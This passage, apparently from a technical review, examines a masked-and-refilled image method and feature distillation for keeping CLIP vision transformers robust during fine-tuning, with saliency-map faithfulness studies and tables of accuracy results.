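Averaging over the heads gives 0.55 for patch 1 and 0.40 for patch 2. Step 4 then accounts for information mixed between patches in earlier layers. If patch 2 had taken in information from patch 1 in the previous layer with a weight of 0.5, patch 1 would gain 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the final scores would be 0.75 and 0.40. Unlike the values of the original map, these scores don't add up to the class score.

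Chefer and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet by gradually removing parts of each image and measuring the accuracy of a ViT-Base model. If the map is good, accuracy should fall slowly when the lowest-scoring parts are removed first and quickly when the highest-scoring parts are removed first. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, as a percentage. Grad-CAM extends the original map by using gradients in place of the classifier's weights.

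| Method | Lowest-scoring parts first (higher is better) | Highest-scoring parts first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 41.5 | 34.1 |
| Attention in the last layer | 45.6 | 24.0 |
| Rollout | 53.1 | 20.1 |
| Chefer and colleagues (2021) | 54.6 | 17.3 |

The 2021 method did best of the four on both tests, but only slightly better than rollout. Chefer and colleagues' earlier, more complicated method from 2020 did about as well, with 54.2 and 17.0. Rollout may do nearly as well despite ignoring the class because many ImageNet pictures have one main object.

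### From scores to object and context patches

Xiao and colleagues turn the scores into a mask by choosing a threshold. Patches that score above it count as the object, and the others count as context. The method can then replace either group with patches from other images.

They had no true outlines for ImageNet's training images, so they checked the masks against outlines drawn by Mask2Former, a segmentation model. For 144 ImageNet classes of dogs, cats and birds, they measured the share of the image that the mask covers, the share of the animal that the mask covers, and intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area where the mask and the animal overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

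| Threshold | Share of image masked | Patches masked, out of 49 | Share of animal masked | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6% | 3 | 17% | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 5 | 23% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 7 | 33% | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 25% | 12 | 48% | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 39% | 19 | 65% | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 27 | 80% | 0.48 |

These averages roughly fit an animal that fills 16 of the 49 patches. At a threshold of 0.3, the mask would cover 19 patches, of which about 11 show the animal and 8 show background, and would leave 5 patches of the animal visible. At 0.5, the mask would cover only 7 patches, about 5 of them on the animal, and would leave 11 patches of the animal visible.

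The map finds the animal better than chance. Its average IoU is 0.45, compared with about 0.22 for a random mask of 19 patches. But masking the entire image would score 0.33, so even the best result in the table, 0.48, is modest. Xiao and colleagues take the rise in IoU at lower thresholds as support for their masks. Some of that rise would happen with any map, because the small masks miss most of the animal and lower thresholds produce larger masks that cover more of it.

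An "object mask" therefore often leaves much of the object in the picture. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the original CLIP may still recognise the object from what remains, which is one reason they refill the masked patches. Conversely, a "context mask" at a threshold of 0.3 would remove about 5 patches of the animal and leave 8 patches of background.

The coarse grid probably accounts for some of the error, since a square patch 32 pixels wide can't follow the outline of a leg or a tail. Zhou and colleagues found that a convolutional network with a 14-by-14 map failed the localisation test on 43.0% of validation images, while the original version, with a 7-by-7 map the same size as ViT-B/32's, failed on 49.3%. They attribute the difference to the coarser grid. Mask2Former's outlines may also contain errors, and results for dogs, cats and birds may not hold for ImageNet's many classes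 of tools, vehicles and buildings.

### When the model relies on the background

Xiao and colleagues compute the map from the model they are fine-tuning. This is circular, because the map is supposed to help correct the model's reliance on background, but that reliance can distort the map.

In the butterfly example, suppose that fine-tuning raises the weight on petals from 1 to 4. The map's values become 4 and 6 in the top row and 8 and 6 in the bottom row. The bottom left corner, which shows only petals, now has the highest score. With a threshold at half the maximum, every corner except the top left counts as part of the object.

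A context mask would then leave the butterfly and the flower together, and an object mask would remove both, so neither edit would separate them. If the map had marked only the flower, replacing either group of patches would still have separated the two. The method is therefore most likely to fail when the model relies on both the object and the background and the map puts them in the same group.

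When checked against Mask2Former, the masks covered the animals more than chance would predict, which suggests that this failure is not universal. But that result is an average over 144 classes, so the failure could still occur in some classes with a strong background cue. Computing the map from the original CLIP would prevent new errors from feeding back into the masks, though backgrounds affect that model's predictions too.

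A map also can't show whether a cue is spurious. Petals and wings both get high scores because they raised the class score. Finding the spurious cue requires knowing from another source where the butterfly is. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, show examples where a vision transformer's map falls mostly on the background. They use a separate segmentation model to find parts such as wings and beaks, then train the classifier so that its maps change. They also count water as useful evidence for a duck, so even the object's outline doesn't determine which cues are legitimate.

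### Are the maps faithful?

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful map as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the model's output, and no others. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a faithful map can still miss the object if the model relies on context. For the masked-image method, a less faithful map that marked only the butterfly could be more useful.

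*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether maps depend on what a model has learned. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, and the other trains a model on shuffled labels. The map should change in both cases. Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

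Later work questioned how much these tests can show. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that random noise maps can score very well because two unrelated noise maps look different. They also found that randomizing only a network's upper layers preserves some of the network's structure, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure too. When they tested methods by covering parts of the image, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. The original tests can still expose a map that does not depend on the model, but they are a poor way to rank methods.

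Planting a known spurious cue in the training data gives a more direct test. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to images of one class. They compared models that relied on the cue with models that did not, testing four kinds of gradient-based map on X-rays and dog photographs.

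The maps usually highlighted a visible tag when the model relied on it, but they did poorly with the blurred background. They also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, plain gradients scored 0.71 for models that used the tag and 0.76 for models that ignored it.

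The researchers also asked 200 people to rate whether a model was fit for use. People who knew about the possible cues and saw maps from one of these methods gave a median rating of 4 out of 5 to models that ignored the cues and 3 to models that relied on one. The researchers did not count a 3 as a rejection. Among people who knew about the cues, only those who saw explanations that score named concepts instead of image regions rejected the flawed models.

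Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They trained a classifier to predict from a map whether the model that produced it relied on a planted cue. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was added noise, compared with 50% for guessing. They also criticised the earlier study's similarity measure, which gave a map of pure noise a score of 0.97 for a known cue. However, their classifier was trained on maps from many models already known to rely on the cue or not. The masked-image method has no such examples and only applies a threshold to the map's scores.

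Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, and it may not carry over to transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. CAM-type methods scored well on a test of whether the map fell inside a box around the object, but a stricter test with pixel-level outlines showed that much of this advantage came from the leniency of the box test. The comparison did not include the method Xiao and colleagues use.

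Newer methods do better on some tests. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed patches from ImageNet pictures one at a time, once starting with the highest-scoring patches and once with the lowest-scoring, then subtracted the first area under the curve from the second. A larger difference suggests a more faithful map. The difference was 0.27 for rollout and 0.38 for BiCAM, the paper's own method.

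AttnLRP, which Elisha and colleagues use, is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods start with the class score and pass it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer so that the total stays the same. AttnLRP applies these rules to both main parts of each transformer layer. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers applied them only inside the attention blocks and skipped the other part.

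Elisha and colleagues argue that keeping the total constant makes the map a faithful account of the prediction. However, many different maps can have the same total. In the first butterfly example, a map that gave 3 to every corner would also add up to 12, even though half of the score came from one corner. Removing patches can help distinguish such maps, but *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that the results depend on how large the removed regions are, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the correct one.

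## How does masking and refilling patches work, and what did it achieve?

The masked-image method of Xiao and colleagues trains a model to classify each ordinary training image and, at the same time, to give an edited copy of that image the same features that the original CLIP gives it. On CLIP ViT-B/32, average accuracy on the five shifted sets was 53.1% with this method and 44.2% with vanilla fine-tuning. Most of the gain came from matching the original model's features, and much less came from editing the images.

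### The algorithm

The method uses two copies of CLIP's image encoder. One copy, f₀, stays frozen and acts as the teacher. The other, f, starts from the same weights and changes during training, together with the classification head g. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute a class activation map for each image x in the batch, using the current fine-tuned model and the correct class.
2. Choose the patches to mask. An object mask takes the patches that score above a threshold, and a context mask takes those that score below it. A random mask takes a fixed share of all patches and needs no map.
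3. Drop the masked patches ("no-fill"), or replace them with patches from the same positions in other images of the batch. Single-fill takes all the replacements from one randomly chosen image. Multi-fill chooses an image at random for each patch separately. The result is the counterfactual image, x_cf.
4. Run x_cf through both encoders and compare the two sets of features.
5. Run the unedited image x through f and g to get a class prediction, and compare it with the label y.
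6. Add the two losses and update f and g.

The total loss for an image is

L = CE(g(f(x)), y) + β · MSE(f₀(x_cf), f(x_cf)).

CE is the cross-entropy loss that vanilla fine-tuning uses. MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the two feature vectors. The constant β weights the second term, and Xiao and colleagues set it to 30 in all their experiments. If x_cf equals x, the second term is feature distillation on unedited images, which is the baseline for judging the effect of editing.

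Most of the training settings follow Wortsman and colleagues' recipe. Xiao and colleagues used AdamW with batches of 512 images for 10 passes through ImageNet, or about 25,000 steps. The learning rate rose to 3 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 500 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. They used a weight decay of 0.1 and capped the length of the gradient at 1. They resized and cropped the images to 224 pixels but applied no data augmentation. Unlike Wortsman and colleagues, they did not use label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class.

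The method uses the frozen encoder, the map and the edited images only during training. The finished model is an ordinary classifier, with the same size and speed as one from vanilla fine-tuning.

### One image, step by step

Suppose the training image shows a red admiral on a flower, and the butterfly fills 16 of the 49 patches. With a threshold of 0.4, the object mask might cover 12 patches, 8 of the butterfly and 4 of petals, which leaves half of the butterfly visible. These numbers are close to the averages that Xiao and colleagues measured for dogs, cats and birds at that threshold.

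For single-fill, the method picks another image from the batch, say a photograph of an angler holding a tench, and copies the 12 patches at the same positions into the gaps. The edited image has 37 patches from the butterfly picture and 12 from the angler photograph, which might show scales, a sleeve or water.

Both encoders turn this composite into a vector of 512 features. If the two vectors differ by 0.1 in every feature, the mean squared error is 0.01, and multiplying by 30 gives 0.3. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the unedited picture, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.1. The total loss is then about 0.4, and three quarters of it comes from the mismatch in features.

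If f has learned to associate the flower with red admirals, its features for the composite may indicate "red admiral" more strongly than the teacher's do. Lowering the second loss reduces this difference.

Multi-fill would instead fill the 12 gaps in this picture with patches from up to 12 photographs. With no-fill, the encoders would receive only the 37 unmasked patches instead of 49. A context mask at the same threshold would replace those 37 patches instead of the 12, leaving 8 patches of butterfly and 4 of petals in the middle of the angler's photograph.

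### Why the edited image has no label

The composite is not labeled "red admiral", because that label may no longer be right. If the mask removed the whole butterfly and left the flower, training on the old label would teach the model to classify flowers as red admirals.

CutMix, which inspired the refilling step, pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights the two labels by area. In the example above, the label would be about 76% "red admiral" and 24% "tench", even though half of the butterfly is missing and the pasted patches may show more of the sleeve than of the fish. The masked-image method avoids this problem by using the teacher's 512 features as the target, which can describe a mixed picture better than one class name can.

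In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to filling gaps with outside content because it can distort an image's meaning. They instead use blurred, averaged and low-detail versions of the image itself, and accept an edit only if the model still predicts the right class. Their objection is strong for a method like theirs, which keeps the original label on edited images, but weaker against Xiao and colleagues, who distort the object on purpose and take the training target from the teacher.

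### The argument for refilling

Dropping patches is simpler than refilling them, and it already separates object from context, at least roughly. Xiao and colleagues argue that it is not enough because the second loss has an effect only when the two encoders disagree. For each feature j, the gradient of β · MSE is

β · (2/512) · (fⱼ(x_cf) − f₀ⱼ(x_cf)),

so it is zero when the features match. In their conference slides, Xiao and colleagues describe the purpose of refilling as "to enlarge the disagreement" between the two models.

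A context mask without refilling leaves only the butterfly. Both the fine-tuned model and the teacher can recognise it, so there may be little disagreement to correct. Pasting in a conflicting background could mislead the fine-tuned model but not the teacher. An object mask without refilling should cause disagreement, because only the fine-tuned model would infer a butterfly from the flower. But the masks are imperfect, so the teacher may still recognise the butterfly from the parts that remain. Refilling the gaps with other content makes this less likely.

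*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) supports the premise that transformers cope well with missing patches. The paper compared a ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer. Patches were blacked out for the ResNet, which needs a complete grid of pixels, and dropped for the transformer. In one example, the ResNet classified a partly blacked-out flatworm as a crossword puzzle or a jigsaw puzzle, apparently because of the pattern of black squares, while the transformer classified it as a flatworm or a sea slug. With a quarter of the image missing, the ResNet's predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. The transformer usually kept its original prediction even with large parts missing.

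Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks on images with half of the patches removed. The ResNet became much more stable, but the transformer hardly changed. Training on images with missing patches may not help a transformer much if it already handles them well.

The class token's features are also fairly stable, and their stability matters more here than that of the predicted class because the second loss compares features. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out random patches in ImageNet's validation images and measured the correlation between the features before and after.

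| Network | 25% of patches blacked out | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| DeiT-B, a vision transformer of "base" size | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| ViT-L, a larger vision transformer | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

A smaller version of DeiT still classified 70% of the images correctly with half of the patches blacked out, while the ResNet-50 classified 0.1% correctly. Vision transformers also did much better than the ResNet when Naseer and colleagues covered mainly the object or mainly the background. A teacher given an image showing half a butterfly may therefore produce features close to those for the whole butterfly.

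These networks learned from ImageNet labels rather than image-text pairs. van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested CLIP ViT-B/32 itself as a zero-shot model on pictures of 18 kinds of military vehicle. They covered growing parts of each picture in grey, averaged the accuracy over all levels from 0% to 100% covered, and divided it by the accuracy on uncovered pictures. A steady decline from the model's initial accuracy of 31.0% to the 5.6% expected from guessing would score about 59%. CLIP scored much higher when one growing block covered the picture from the left (75.0%) than when the covered squares were scattered at random (57.5%). The test set had only about 30 pictures per class, and each test ran only once.

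Filling the gaps with black or grey would also remove the object, but the fill itself can affect the prediction. When Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out irrelevant parts of brain scans in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, a fine-tuned vision transformer's predictions shifted from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumours were still visible. Disagreement on such images might reflect how the two encoders respond to black squares rather than how they use the background. Dropping patches avoids this problem, which is why Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) do it in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* to measure how much each patch matters to a prediction. Filling the gaps with patches from real photographs avoids large blank areas but adds sharp edges and unrelated objects.

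The gradient depends on differences between the two models' features, which can be large even when both models predict the same class. Unedited images already produce plenty of these differences, which is why distillation works well without any editing. This weakens the argument for refilling, which depends on the assumption that useful disagreement arises mainly when the models predict different classes.

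### How much each ingredient adds

Xiao and colleagues tested all nine combinations of masking and refilling on CLIP ViT-B/32, as well as distillation on unedited images. These results show the contribution of each ingredient:

| Training on ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy (ID) | Average of five shifted sets (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 63.4% | 48.7% |
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 75.9% | 44.2% |
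| Distillation on unedited images | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Object mask, patches dropped | 77.7% | 51.9% |
| Random mask, single-fill | 77.6% | 52.7% |
| Object mask, single-fill | 77.5% | 53.1% |

The full method gains 8.9 points of OOD accuracy over vanilla fine-tuning. Distillation on unedited images provides 7.1 of those points (about 80%), and editing the images adds the other 1.8. Morelli and colleagues similarly found that a simple penalty on changes to the features of unedited images recovers most of the lost robustness.

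The nine combinations show which part of the editing matters. Each cell gives the average OOD accuracy, with ImageNet accuracy in brackets.

| Masked patches | Dropped | Refilled from one image | Refilled from many images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.2% (77.5%) | 52.7% (77.6%) | 51.9% (78.0%) |
| Context | 51.1% (77.8%) | 52.6% (77.2%) | 51.1% (78.2%) |
| Object | 51.9% (77.7%) | 53.1% (77.5%) | 52.6% (77.9%) |

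Masking without refilling barely changes OOD accuracy. Compared with distillation on unedited images, it lowers the average by 0.1 points for random masks and 0.2 for context masks, and raises it by 0.6 for object masks. Refilling from one image then adds 1.2 to 1.5 points for every kind of mask. These results are consistent with the evidence that transformers tolerate missing patches.

Refilling from many images helps less than refilling from one, and with context masks it doesn't help at all. This is possibly because 12 neighbouring patches from one photograph can still show part of an object or scene, which gives the encoders something meaningful to represent, while patches from 12 different photographs are closer to noise.

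Object masks, which rely on the activation map, beat random masks by 0.4 points with single-fill, and by 0.7 points both when the patches are dropped and when they are filled from many images. Context masks also rely on the map, but they never did better than random masks. Xiao and colleagues had expected random masks to do worse because such masks leave much of the original content in place. They cite MAE, a pre-training method in which a model can plausibly reconstruct an image after losing 75% of its patches. But a random mask with single-fill did better than any version without refilling.

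All of these results are averages over three training runs, but Xiao and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied. Morelli and colleagues' method had a standard deviation of 0.1 points over three runs on a similar average. If the variation was similar here, chance would probably not explain a gap of 0.4 points. The gap is also in the same direction in all three columns.

Still, the map may not be the cause, because object masks and random masks can differ in size as well as position. At the thresholds that Xiao and colleagues tried, from 0.6 down to 0.3, object masks covered roughly 10% to 39% of the image, while random masks covered 25%, 50% or 75%. A fair test of the map would compare its masks with random masks of the same size.

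The 53.1% OOD average for object masks with single-fill is probably slightly optimistic, because it is the best of nine results on the test sets. Xiao and colleagues used ImageNet validation accuracy to choose the threshold or masking rate for each combination, but choosing the combination the same way would have led them to context masks with multi-fill. That combination had the highest ImageNet accuracy, at 78.2%, and its OOD average of 51.1% is slightly below that of distillation without editing.

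The baseline, distillation on unedited images, may also be a little too low. All versions use β = 30, but the two encoders probably differ more on strange composites than on ordinary photographs, so the same β would constrain the features more strongly when the images are edited. A larger β might have improved the baseline and reduced the 1.8-point advantage of editing.

Random masks are an attractive compromise for practitioners. They score 0.4 points lower than masks based on activation maps, but they avoid the extra forward and backward pass needed to compute a map at every training step. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training with Grad-CAM maps took 1.25 times as long as ordinary training and used 1.63 times as much memory.

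### Where the editing helps

The benefit of editing is very uneven across the test sets:

| Test set | Zero-shot | Vanilla fine-tuning | Distillation, unedited images | Object mask, single-fill | Gain from editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 55.9% | 64.7% | 66.5% | 67.1% | 0.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 69.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 69.7% | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.3% | 39.8% | 45.6% | 46.9% | 1.3 |
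| ObjectNet | 44.5% | 39.5% | 45.3% | 48.0% | 2.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 31.4% | 20.0% | 29.8% | 33.8% | 4.0 |

On ImageNet-R, distillation alone recovers almost all the accuracy lost in fine-tuning, and editing adds only half a point. On ImageNet-A, distillation alone leaves the model 1.6 points below the zero-shot model, while adding the edited images brings it 2.4 points above. Editing also clearly improves accuracy on ObjectNet, which together with ImageNet-A accounts for about three quarters of the total gain from editing.

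Xiao and colleagues point to ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as evidence that their method is "particularly effective when objects are shown in unusual contexts". The pattern fits their causal account, since ObjectNet changes backgrounds while ImageNet-R mainly changes style.

Random masks, however, produce nearly the same pattern. With single-fill, they reach 47.8% on ObjectNet and 33.4% on ImageNet-A, gains of 2.5 and 3.6 points, compared with 2.7 and 4.0 for masks that take the object's location into account. Random masks still break up some combinations of object and background, so their success doesn't contradict the causal account, but it suggests that separating the two precisely is not very important.

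The causal account also predicts that the map will help most where backgrounds are unusual. With single-fill, switching from random to object masks adds 0.7 points on ImageNet-R and 0.5 on ImageNet-Sketch, but 0.4 on ImageNet-A and only 0.2 on ObjectNet. These differences don't follow the predicted order, though they are too small to support a firm conclusion.

Refilling helps on more than the test sets with unusual backgrounds. With object masks, single-fill beats dropping the patches by 2.3 points on ImageNet-A and 1.2 on ObjectNet, and also by 2.1 on ImageNet-R. Dropping the patches had reduced accuracy on ImageNet-R to 67.6%, compared with 69.2% for distillation on unedited images, and refilling made up the loss. Perhaps matching the teacher on incomplete images does less to preserve the model's features for complete ones.

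A simpler explanation is that the composites widen the range of inputs on which the fine-tuned model must agree with the teacher. Any unusual but meaningful image might then help, whether or not it separates an object from its background. Refilling patches only from images of the same class could test this. Most of those images would share the typical background, so the gain should shrink if the causal account is right and change little if the simpler one is.

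### Results on other models

On the larger CLIP ViT-B/16, object masks with single-fill reached 82.4% on ImageNet and averaged 63.3% on the five shifted sets, compared with 80.7% and 52.8% for vanilla fine-tuning. Multi-fill again did slightly better on ImageNet (82.5%) but worse on the shifted sets (62.3%). Xiao and colleagues give no result for distillation on unedited images with this model, so we can't tell how much of the 10.5-point gain on the shifted sets came from distillation and how much from editing.

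*Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024) calls the method Mask-Fill and lists the same accuracies as the original paper for both models on every test set. This exact match indicates that the figures come from the original paper and are not an independent replication.

Chen and colleagues did run the method again and found almost no benefit. These are their results after training on ImageNet:

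| Network | Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, encoder frozen | Conventional | 71.44% | 31.63% | 33.94% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, encoder frozen | Masked-image method | 71.54% | 31.65% | 33.99% |
| ViT-B/16, all weights trained | Conventional | 79.01% | 37.05% | 25.07% |
| ViT-B/16, all weights trained | Masked-image method | 79.12% | 37.23% | 25.10% |
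| ResNet-101, all weights trained | Conventional | 79.01% | 36.79% | 25.72% |
| ResNet-101, all weights trained | Masked-image method | 78.90% | 36.57% | 25.72% |

The CLIP result is not a real test of the method. The encoder is frozen, so f and f₀ always produce the same features, and the second loss is zero for any image, edited or not. Only the head is trained, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

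The other two networks' features could change during training, but neither network is a CLIP model. Their accuracy on ImageNet-R was below 38%, compared with 69.3% for zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32, so their frozen copies probably had much less robustness to preserve. The two papers may also score ImageNet-R differently. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, one thirtieth of Xiao and colleagues', which would keep the features closer to their starting point even without distillation. Their results suggest that the method doesn't work for every network, but they don't contradict the gains for a fully fine-tuned CLIP.

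### Limitations

Xiao and colleagues name two limitations of their method. One is that it refills masked areas without regard to what the new patches show. A butterfly's flower might be replaced with another flower, or with part of a plain wall that does nothing to change the fine-tuned model's prediction. They think this is why context masks do less well than object masks. An object mask can work with any patches that hide what is left of the object, but a context mask works only if the new surroundings conflict with the old ones.

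The other limitation is that distillation acts on the encoder but not on the classification head. The head appears only in the cross-entropy term, so it learns from unedited images, in which butterflies and flowers still appear together. If the teacher's features describe the flower, the distillation loss could be zero while the head still used the flower as evidence for a red admiral.

This is a serious gap in a method designed to break spurious correlations, but it may matter little on the usual test sets. Linear probing also trains the head without any safeguard, and on those test sets it lowered the accuracy of Wortsman and colleagues' largest CLIP model only slightly. The risk is greater for a dataset in which nearly every image of a class has the same background. A loss on the class scores would constrain the head as well. When Xiao and colleagues added one, with a WiSE-FT model as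 a second teacher, ID and OOD accuracy both rose slightly, although that loss also used unedited images.

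## What does feature distillation preserve, and how much of the gain does it explain?

Feature distillation penalises a model for representing images differently from the original model while it learns from new labels. On CLIP ViT-B/32, distillation on unedited images produced about 80% of the masked-image method's gain in OOD accuracy, and results on ViT-B/16 suggest that a well-tuned version could produce nearly all of it. The benefit is less reliable when the original model performs poorly on the task.

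The simplest version adds one term to the classification loss:

L = CE + λ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖².

As before, f₀ is the frozen original encoder and f is the one being fine-tuned. The added term is usually called an L2 penalty, and λ sets its strength. Xiao and colleagues average the squared differences over the 512 features instead of summing them, so their weight of 30 corresponds to a λ of about 0.06.

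Other methods compare a different layer, use different images, or measure the difference in another way. These choices determine which parts of the original model's behaviour the penalty preserves.

### A penalty on features or on weights

An older method, L2-SP, penalises changes to the encoder's weights with the term λ‖θ − θ₀‖². But the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how differently the models behave. For example, in a network that multiplies its input by b and then by v, the settings v = 1, b = 4 and v = 4, b = 1 give the same output for every input, although they are 4.2 apart. Changing v from 1 to 2 while b stays at 4 moves the weights a distance of only 1, but doubles every output.

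Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, therefore penalise changes to the features. Their method, LDIFS, adds the term

λ · (1/N) Σ ‖Φ(xᵢ) − Φ₀(xᵢ)‖²,

where Φ joins the outputs of several layers into one long vector. The images xᵢ are the fine-tuning images.

They tested how much fine-tuning on one dataset damages features that are useful for others. For each of the other datasets, they trained a linear probe on the encoder before and after fine-tuning and compared the two accuracies. This comparison differs from OOD accuracy because each of the other datasets has its own classes, and the probes are trained on that dataset's labels.

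The table shows results for CLIP ViT-B/32. Each cell gives accuracy on the fine-tuning dataset, with the average change on the other datasets in brackets. All three versions start with a head trained by linear probing.

| Fine-tuning dataset | No penalty | Penalty on weights | Penalty on features (LDIFS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.5% (−8.7) | 96.5% (−2.1) | 97.0% (−0.3) |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98.9% (−3.8) | 98.2% (−0.9) | 98.2% (+1.3) |
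| ImageNet | 82.1% (−0.9) | 80.8% (−0.1) | 82.2% (+0.4) |

Both penalties prevented most of the damage, but on ImageNet the weight penalty (L2-SP) lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, while the feature penalty (LDIFS) did not lower it. With LDIFS, the weights moved further from their starting values than with L2-SP, but the features stayed closer to theirs, even for images unlike the training data. For example, after fine-tuning on satellite images with LDIFS, the features of traffic signs and everyday objects had changed little.

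Mukhoti and colleagues report that preserving the last layer's features alone does not prevent forgetting, but Morelli and colleagues found that an L2 penalty on only the final features did. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, they classified images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and STL-10 using CLIP's text vectors for those datasets' class names. Average accuracy was 86.7% for the original model, 83.1% after vanilla fine-tuning and 87.8% with the penalty. These datasets mostly show everyday objects, as ImageNet does, so preserving the last layer's features may be enough for them but not for house numbers or satellite images.

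Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, ran both kinds of penalty on three CLIP models:

| CLIP model | Accuracy | Zero-shot | Vanilla | L2-SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet (ID) | 63.3% | 76.2% | 77.6% | 77.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | OOD average | 49.8% | 45.4% | 47.5% | 50.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet (ID) | 68.3% | 81.3% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | OOD average | 59.4% | 54.1% | 62.4% | 60.5% |
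| ResNet-50 | ImageNet (ID) | 59.8% | 76.2% | 64.4% | 76.4% |
| ResNet-50 | OOD average | 43.6% | 41.6% | 42.4% | 41.7% |

On ViT-B/16, L2-SP had higher OOD accuracy than LDIFS, but its ImageNet accuracy was almost 6 points lower. On ViT-B/32, L2-SP barely restrained the model. LDIFS preserved ImageNet accuracy on all three models, but it hardly improved the ResNet's OOD accuracy.

### Preserving what text can describe

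CLIP's text encoder offers another way to choose what to protect. CAR-FT, the method in *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, aims to stop the model from forgetting whether a picture is a photograph, a sketch or a painting. It uses text vectors for phrases that describe a context, averaged over all class names, as the rows of a matrix W_ctx. From these it computes a probability for each context,

p(x) = softmax(W_ctx f(x)),

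and adds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' probabilities to the loss:

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀ ln(p₀ / p).

Suppose the original model gives a picture probabilities of 0.8 for "photo", 0.1 for "sketch" and 0.1 for "painting", and the fine-tuned model gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The divergence is about 0.12. It would be zero if the probabilities matched, even if the features differed in other ways. With the 80 sentence templates that CLIP's makers used for ImageNet, the probabilities would depend on at most 79 of the 512 directions in feature space, so the features could change along the other directions without affecting the divergence.

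Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, replace the context phrases with meaningless strings of tokens drawn at random from the text encoder's vocabulary. If gₘ is the vector of the m-th random text, the added term is

(1/2M) Σ (gₘ · f(x) − gₘ · f₀(x))².

This keeps each image's match to arbitrary texts fixed. It is close to an L2 penalty because each term is the squared change in the features along the direction gₘ. If the text vectors were spread evenly over all directions, the average would be proportional to ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖².

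CAR-FT scored 43.3% on the infographics in DomainNet, a dataset with pictures in several styles. Replacing its KL divergence with squared error added 1.2 points, replacing its context phrases with random texts added 2.5, and doing both added 2.7. Protecting a wide range of directions therefore seems to matter more than the choice of distance.

Nam and colleagues also repeated Kumar and colleagues' measurement of how far fine-tuning moves features. In their CLIP vision transformers, the features of shifted images moved further than those of ID images, which is the opposite of what the feature-distortion theory predicts. Distillation can still help, since it limits feature changes wherever they occur, but its success is not evidence for that theory.

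The benefit of these methods varies greatly from paper to paper. These are results for CAR-FT on CLIP ViT-B/16, averaged over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A:

| Source | Vanilla fine-tuning | CAR-FT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* | 54.0% | 63.0% | 9.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 54.1% | 59.3% | 5.2 |
| Morelli and colleagues, reprinted from Kim and colleagues | 59.1% | 62.5% | 3.4 |
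| Nam and colleagues | 57.1% | 59.4% | 2.3 |

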